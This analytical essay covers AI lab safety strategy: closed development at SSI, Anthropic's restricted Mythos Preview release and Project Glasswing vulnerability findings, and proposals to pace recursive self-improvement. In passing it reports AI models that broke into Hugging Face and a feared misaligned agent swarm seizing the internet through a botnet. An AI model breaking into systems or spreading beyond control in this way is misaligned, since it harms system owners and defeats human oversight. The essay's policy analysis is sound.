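The history of safety frameworks supports the view that a lab can raise safety standards from second place. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of Claude, so the practice that spread furthest began at a lab that was not leading. Amodei can answer that a leader would have had more influence, as he says experience has repeatedly taught him, but a trailing lab evidently had enough to change the industry. Calvin reports that Anthropic nevertheless remarked, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from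 second place". Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled that better.

Whether the standards at the "top" are high enough depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Anthropic's 2023 statement distinguished optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are nearly enough, from intermediate ones that require a large scientific effort and pessimistic ones in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. Spreading good practice helps most in the intermediate scenarios. Amodei writes as if the world is in one of them, since he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

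Anthropic said that in a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to gather evidence of the danger and sound the alarm. It had hoped that a model crossing one of its capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly failed, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. A lab can't set an example with safeguards it can't implement alone, so Anthropic has largely accepted Mowshowitz's criticism on this point.

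### An argument any lab can use

Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) observes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that leaders of several AI companies excuse themselves by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three go faster. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement by prominent critics who accused Anthropic of this kind of racing. The critics pointed out that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control.

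An argument can be true of one lab even if its rivals misuse it, but a lab is a poor judge of whether the argument is true of itself. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to believe the worst of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration. Distrust also weakens the race to the top. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's example may have little effect on rivals unless the labs trust and cooperate with one another.

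Soares does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would, but he insists that anyone who does so must do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. This is a useful test, because a company that merely wanted an excuse to go fast would have little reason to seek laws that slow it down. Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. It pushed for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed, but GovAI judged in early 2026 that its lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Later that year, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei wrote instead that a federal law should primarily be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

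## The case for keeping models closed until they are safe

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue on safety grounds for selling models while they develop much more powerful ones. Advocates of closed development would sell nothing in the meantime. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started a company in 2024 to follow this plan.

### What a lab gains by not selling

A lab without customers has no launch date to meet, so if its researchers find something worrying late in training, they can spend three months on it without having to explain the delay to paying customers. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called the market a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on companies. He added that products take resources away from research, because a company that sells a model needs computing power to run it for customers, a large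 staff of engineers and salespeople, and researchers to work on product features.

The public can't misuse a model that a lab keeps closed, so the lab doesn't need filters that also get in the way of legitimate users. It still has to worry about misuse by its own staff and theft of the model.

Rivals also gain less from a lab that keeps its models closed. Once a model is released, they can train their own models on its outputs or use it to speed up their research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, mostly argues against holding models back, but says this is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing them because it brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leading lab's advantage. A closed lab also has no hit product like ChatGPT to spur its rivals, although news of a large investment in a secretive lab can spur them too.

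The best argument for closed development is that it makes stopping easier. Once thousands of businesses depend on a lab's models and its investors expect growth, a halt hurts people who had no part in the decision. A lab that has never sold anything can halt with much less disruption. It can also release a withheld model later, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the harm.

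### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In their June 2024 launch statement, which Fortune (2024) quoted, the founders described SSI as "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map". The company promised to have no product cycles and to insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quoted Sutskever as saying that "safe" meant safe like nuclear safety, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies.

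The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so the plan delays public release but not training or internal use. It works only if safety research does stay ahead, and the founders did not explain how to measure that.

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the Patel interview. Sutskever thought this was enough, since rivals spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that other labs split their computing power among many projects, and that proving a new idea rarely requires the largest computer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed no more than 64 2017-era chips for any one experiment.

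Sutskever conceded that building the best system takes far more computing power. Eight months later, on July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of its newest chips, which together would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Reuters and Bloomberg put it at roughly $5 billion, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*.

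By November 25, 2026, SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said it would launch a model in August, but it did not. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

SSI has also resisted selling itself. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025, and Gross left for Meta that June. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that he was flattered by rumours of such offers but focused on "seeing our work through". So the plan has protected SSI from product deadlines for more than two years, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept safety ahead of capabilities.

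### Sutskever's change of mind

Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still intended a "straight shot", going directly to superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. "Maybe," he answered. He still saw much merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it would be valuable to have the best AI "out there impacting the world".

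Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He thought people, including most AI researchers, find it very hard to imagine AI much stronger than what they use every day, and that reading an essay about a future system is no substitute for watching one work. He expected that as AI became visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and competing companies would cooperate on safety and become "much more paranoid".

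This supports OpenAI's argument that society needs to see each level of AI to adjust to it. It gives less support to OpenAI's claim that labs learn from public use how to make their models safe. Patel made that second argument in the interview, pointing out that aircraft and Linux became more reliable because people noticed failures in use and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the plans differ in what a company releases first.

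He said only that his change of mind "may" find its way into SSI's plans. In the Nvidia announcement, SSI still called itself a straight-shot lab with one product. The interview shows that the best-known advocate of closed development sees a real drawback in it, but nobody outside SSI knows how its research has gone, so we can't conclude that closed development failed.

Sutskever's description of superintelligence is harder to reconcile with SSI's plan. He imagines something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job, so releasing it would involve a period of trial and error. If the system keeps learning after release, the lab can't finish making it safe beforehand. It can test how the system learns and how it behaves at first, but not what it will learn in thousands of different workplaces. SSI would then have to learn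 some of what OpenAI wants to learn from public use in the same way, but starting with a much more powerful system.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Restricted release is a partial form of closed development, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the main example. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version, Mythos Preview, internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7, the company announced that it did not plan to make this version generally available.

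Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the decision. Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

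Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses. It also expected other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safety, to reach the same level of capability before long, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

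Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. A restricted release can therefore still bring in money, and it doesn't require complete secrecy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not commercially available.

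In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The model used in the project also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

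Repairs went more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. People had carefully checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

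The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Few flaws had been patched partly because Anthropic was only about halfway through the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Publishing details sooner would have helped attackers. Outside testers disagreed with Schneier about the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

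Schneier's argument about trust is stronger. VulnCheck, which examined Glasswing's findings from outside, described a group of reports that included three false positives, a bug that was not a vulnerability and one confirmed vulnerability. It also pointed out that Claude had scored the severity of the flaws. There is some reason to be cautious about those scores, since Anthropic's own checks found that more than a third of the flaws Mythos rated as serious were less serious or not real. But the checks also confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, which is still a large number.

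A head start is only useful if defenders finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, but wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Holding the model back thus gave the partners roughly half a year, long enough for Mozilla to repair its browser but probably not for overworked volunteers to clear their backlog.

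Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in the summer of 2026 under another name, Claude Fable, but kept Mythos itself restricted. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, anyone can use Fable 5.1, but organisations have to request access to Mythos 5.1. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify. This is a sensible way to end a hold, because a lab that can vary access by user doesn't have to declare a model safe for everybody at once.

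### When the government holds a model back

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, but the US government prompted two other holds in 2026. It issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over national security concerns about their cyber capabilities, and had lifted the restrictions on Fable by July 21. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarked that the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

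Of these cases, only the Mythos Preview hold is evidence that a lab will give up revenue voluntarily. A company that obeys a government order, or agrees to a request from a government that can issue one, may still have wanted to launch. One advantage of government holds is that officials don't lose sales when a model is late.

The holds also affected different stages of a lab's work. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout the voluntary hold. According to the essay on delaying deployment, the directive on Fable may have delayed internal use as well as public release, though it did not delay development. Keeping a model from the public while its developer uses it to build the next one may itself be dangerous, which is the essay's main objection to such holds.

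### Who pays, who checks and who decides

Closed development is expensive, and a lab that sells nothing needs investors who will wait. SSI has raised about $8 billion, less than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

Investors can exert commercial pressure even when there are no customers. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. It named no source, but such pressure would be unsurprising at a company that Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, valued at $32 billion with no revenue. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and still sell its other models, but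 SSI plans only one product, so its investors' returns would depend entirely on one decision about whether that product was safe. SSI's plan avoids many smaller temptations to release too early, but it may make the temptation to release that one product very large.

A closed lab also escapes most of the scrutiny that comes with a launch, because customers can't report faults and independent researchers can't test the model. According to the essay on delaying deployment, California's law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report on catastrophic risks before it publicly deploys a frontier model. A lab with no revenue and no public model meets neither condition. Nvidia said it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before agreeing to the partnership, but Nvidia invests in SSI and supplies its chips, so it is hardly an independent judge of safety.

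Closed development doesn't require any of this secrecy. A lab can invite outside testers and publish its safety results without releasing the model, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This would expose the lab to some of the copying it wants to avoid, though publishing a report on a model's behaviour reveals much less than releasing the model.

The hardest problem is deciding when a system is safe enough to release. Anthropic set a fairly narrow condition for releasing Mythos, that its safeguards had to stop people from misusing the model's hacking abilities, but it still had to judge its own work while rivals were catching up. SSI has a much broader goal and has published no test that its system must pass. Sutskever is its chief executive and its technical team reports to him, so the person with the most invested in the research would also have the most say over whether it had succeeded.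 His comparison with nuclear safety suggests a better arrangement, since the operator of a nuclear plant needs a regulator's permission to run it.

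## The case for slowing development itself, and the case against

Safe Superintelligence withholds its models from the public, but its founders set out to improve them as fast as they safely could. People who want to slow development itself think labs should limit how quickly models gain capabilities, rather than how quickly they reach the public, because a model can do harm as soon as it exists. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so delaying its public release would not have prevented the break-in.

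### What the extra time would be for

Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, runs one of the fastest labs. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause, because it was unclear what researchers would do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

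Two things changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI. Then the Hugging Face break-in happened. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, but the case for more time doesn't depend on the exact figure.

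Amodei now calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He wants researchers to spend the extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI used.

AI tools may make each month of that research more productive. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days each to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, so it shows little about research in general, but it suggests that safety researchers given an extra year could work faster than they used to.

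Amodei's point about 2023 can also count against slowing down now. If researchers learn more from the models of 2026 than they did from those of 2023, they will presumably learn even more from the models of 2028, and a lab could use this reasoning to put off slowing down forever. His answer has to be that models eventually become too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. If so, the best time to slow down is after models begin to show the faults that matter but before those faults can cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that models have begun to show these faults, and nobody knows how long it will be before the faults can cause a catastrophe.

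### From three steps to a speed limit

The first step in Amodei's September plan was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted without waiting for its rivals. The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, because some of the most useful agreements would be legally difficult. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back what they sell. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while accounting for how hard compliance is to verify. The steps need not happen in that order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

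Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, and progress would "still seem fast".

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A company that obeyed all the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness. California's law requires a report on catastrophic risks before public deployment, so Amodei's proposal would move the first check much earlier.

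The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He proposes to draw a line between the two with a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

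A rule that makes a lab wait 90 days before using its newest model for research would slow the lab most, proportionally, when progress is fastest. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the newest model makes research twice as fast as the previous model did, and that with its help the lab can build the next one in four months. Under the rule, the lab spends the first three months working with the older model and makes as much progress as it would have made in a month and a half with the newer one. It then needs another two and a half months, so the next model arrives after five and a half months instead of four. Now suppose AI has become so useful that the lab could build the next model in one month with the newest model. It would need two months with the older one, so the rule doubles the time.

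Under the rule, a lab could still sell the new model during the wait or use it for safety research, so the rule would cost less revenue than a ban on release. But someone would have to decide which improvements are "significant", and a lab could try to avoid the rule by making many small ones. Safety research and capability research also overlap. For example, a method that makes an agent follow instructions for longer makes it both safer and more useful.

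Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which is much shorter than what Amodei wants the law to require.

### What the labs' employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, six weeks before Amodei's first essay, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

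The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later, with a third party's support.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. By August 4 the list had more than 1,300 signatories, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer had endorsed the request in *STATEMENT* (2026).

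The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories' seniority makes the list more impressive than those percentages, because people who set the pace of development at a lab were asking for a way to slow it.

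OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, had pointed to the same need. The endorsements committed neither company to a date, limit or condition for slowing down.

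The wording was broad enough for people who want very different things. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Under Ball's slowdown, progress could still speed up, but by less than it otherwise would. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that it was prudent to prepare for one.

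Nate Soares thought the statement played down the danger. He objected to its talk of realising AI's potential and compared the signatories to engineers who praise a bridge's effect on commuting when many experts expect it to collapse. He also doubted that security measures would help once self-improvement began in earnest. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the vagueness, because a blunter statement would have had fewer and less senior signatories. His defence seems right for a request to build tools, which are useful whether one fears a difficult year or extinction, but such a vague statement would be a poor basis for deciding when to use them.

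### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, wants to go much further than Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group welcomes his November essay as a step in the right direction but sets out two disagreements.

Amodei and Lifland seem to disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Lifland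 admits that Amodei doesn't explicitly say a domestic slowdown would be enough, and Amodei's plan does include coordination with China.

The other disagreement is about pausing. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. If he came to think otherwise, Anthropic would stop. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.

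The group supports Amodei's waiting period but doubts that it would achieve much. It modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, and generously assumed that the wait would apply to every improvement, however small. In the median result, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, the wait alone would provide only a fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from the last of his five principles, which would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

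Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe enough. But a cap is cruder because it would also hold back harmless research unless the rules exempted safety work.

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a long pause. The AI Futures Project can accept this and still want to pause, because humanity can recover from late cures but not from extinction. How long a pause is justified depends on how likely extinction is and how much each year of delay reduces that likelihood, and the two sides have no agreed way to measure either.

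### The fear of losing to China

After the employees' statement, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei takes this concern seriously. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

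That estimate is a problem for his own plan. If America slowed down by a year or two and China did not, the lead would disappear before the safety research was finished. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem, since a six-month pause for negotiations would use up between half and all of the lead.

Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security. The lead may also shrink more slowly than the simple arithmetic implies, because Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. To the extent that they depend on this, slower progress in America would slow them too, although developers that are already close behind need those outputs less.

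In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, or how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but a country can win the race and lose control of what it has built, so keeping the lead can't be the only aim.

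An agreement with China would remove much of the difficulty if each side could verify the other's compliance. When Anthropic first raised the idea in June, it loosely compared such an agreement to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, so the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for verification tools before asking for a treaty.

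They also need a willing government. On September 14, President Trump told a conference by phone that AI's dangers were a "hoax" and that efforts to slow its development were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). By the end of the month he had dined with Amodei and persuaded the main AI companies to sign a set of safety principles, so his position may be less fixed than "hoax" suggests.

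### Open models and the need for defence

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that several industry leaders quickly supported Amodei's September plan, including Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not. His advice at a San Francisco conference that month was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang thinks that panic about AI has created a false choice between speed and safety. He is partly right, since everyone welcomes faster work on monitoring or security, but a lab does face that choice when it decides whether to start the next training run before it understands the last model. Nvidia also sells chips to these labs, which would need fewer of them if they slowed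 down.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objects to concentrated control. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the New York Times quoted Zuckerberg's complaint that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". He and Huang later became the leading defenders of the White House's light regulation. Ifeng's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Zuckerberg opposed slowing development in coordination with the government. When Amodei raised his safety concerns at a White House lunch in September, Zuckerberg replied that the best solution was for the whole industry to put the new principles into practice.

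Days before the employees' statement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented open-weights models as a route to safety. They appealed to a long tradition of learning from and improving existing technologies, which they traced to the open-source software movement. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, which the programmer Simon Willison summarised. Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

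Openness and pacing conflict less than the exchange suggests. A rule that applied only to the most capable models could exempt weaker open models, which many people could still inspect and adapt. The conflict becomes serious when an open model reaches the frontier. Anyone with enough computing power could then use it to help build a stronger one, and no agency could enforce a waiting period on people it couldn't identify. Zuckerberg's worry about control is also reasonable if only a few large companies can afford to comply with the rules.

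Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports a slowdown, so his objection is harder for other supporters to dismiss. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* and warned against racing in his essay *An Alien Mind*. But he also argued there that the world needs smarter models to defend itself. If careful labs slow down and careless ones don't, defenders could lose their short head start over attackers.

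These views are compatible if a slowdown restricts only some uses of a model. Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab could use its best model to repair software from the first day, as long as it didn't also use the model to make a more capable successor. Defenders would still get each new generation somewhat later. Whether that leaves them worse off depends mainly on whether attackers' models are delayed too, so the problem of China and of open models at the frontier applies here as well.

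### Who should set the pace

Some critics don't believe the people calling for a slowdown. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Others think established companies are trying to keep out competitors. A company can, however, sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as one in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. A company can also use the dilemma as an excuse, and the test is whether it supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals.

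Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to design the rules. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and that all of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic. He thinks a company can't be relied on to keep putting its moral concerns ahead of its financial interests when the two conflict.

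Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but those supervisors matter because a government put them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and evaluators paid well by the industry would depend on it. He expects the arrangement to resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron more than modern bank supervision.

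Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair. Amodei had already called on governments in September to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in November he asked for a law letting officials stop a company's training runs, including Anthropic's. That law would address the complaint about enforcement, but not the one about pay unless it also specified how evaluators would be chosen and funded.

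Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI was at least partly an exception. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Brockman also called for shared safety standards in their proposal for limits, published the same day as Amodei's November essay.

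Some lab employees agree with Karpf that companies shouldn't set the pace. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wants democratic processes to decide it. He would start by making companies disclose more about their training runs and internal use, since voters and officials need that information to decide. If a government decides, officials may judge a model badly or block it for political reasons, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls anyway, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would still let the government block training and release, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

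## Does commercial pressure cut into safety work?

Lifland's distrust of companies would matter less if labs kept their launch schedules out of their safety decisions. To meet a product roadmap, leaders may set a launch date before the tests are finished, or bring it forward because a rival has launched something better. They may also move staff and computing power from safety work to products, or loosen the company's rules because competitors don't follow similar ones. The evidence is much better for dates and rules than for staff and computing power.

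### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, three anonymous people said that some safety staff had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

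OpenAI confirmed much of this. A member of its preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had expected this, so it held dry runs, lined up human evaluators in different cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. It also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

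The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing an alarming model. But it could only protect against dangers that a week of testing would reveal. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, which made the hurry less risky than it would have been with a model close to a dangerous level of capability. Still, OpenAI should have set the launch date based on the test results instead of limiting the tests to meet the date.

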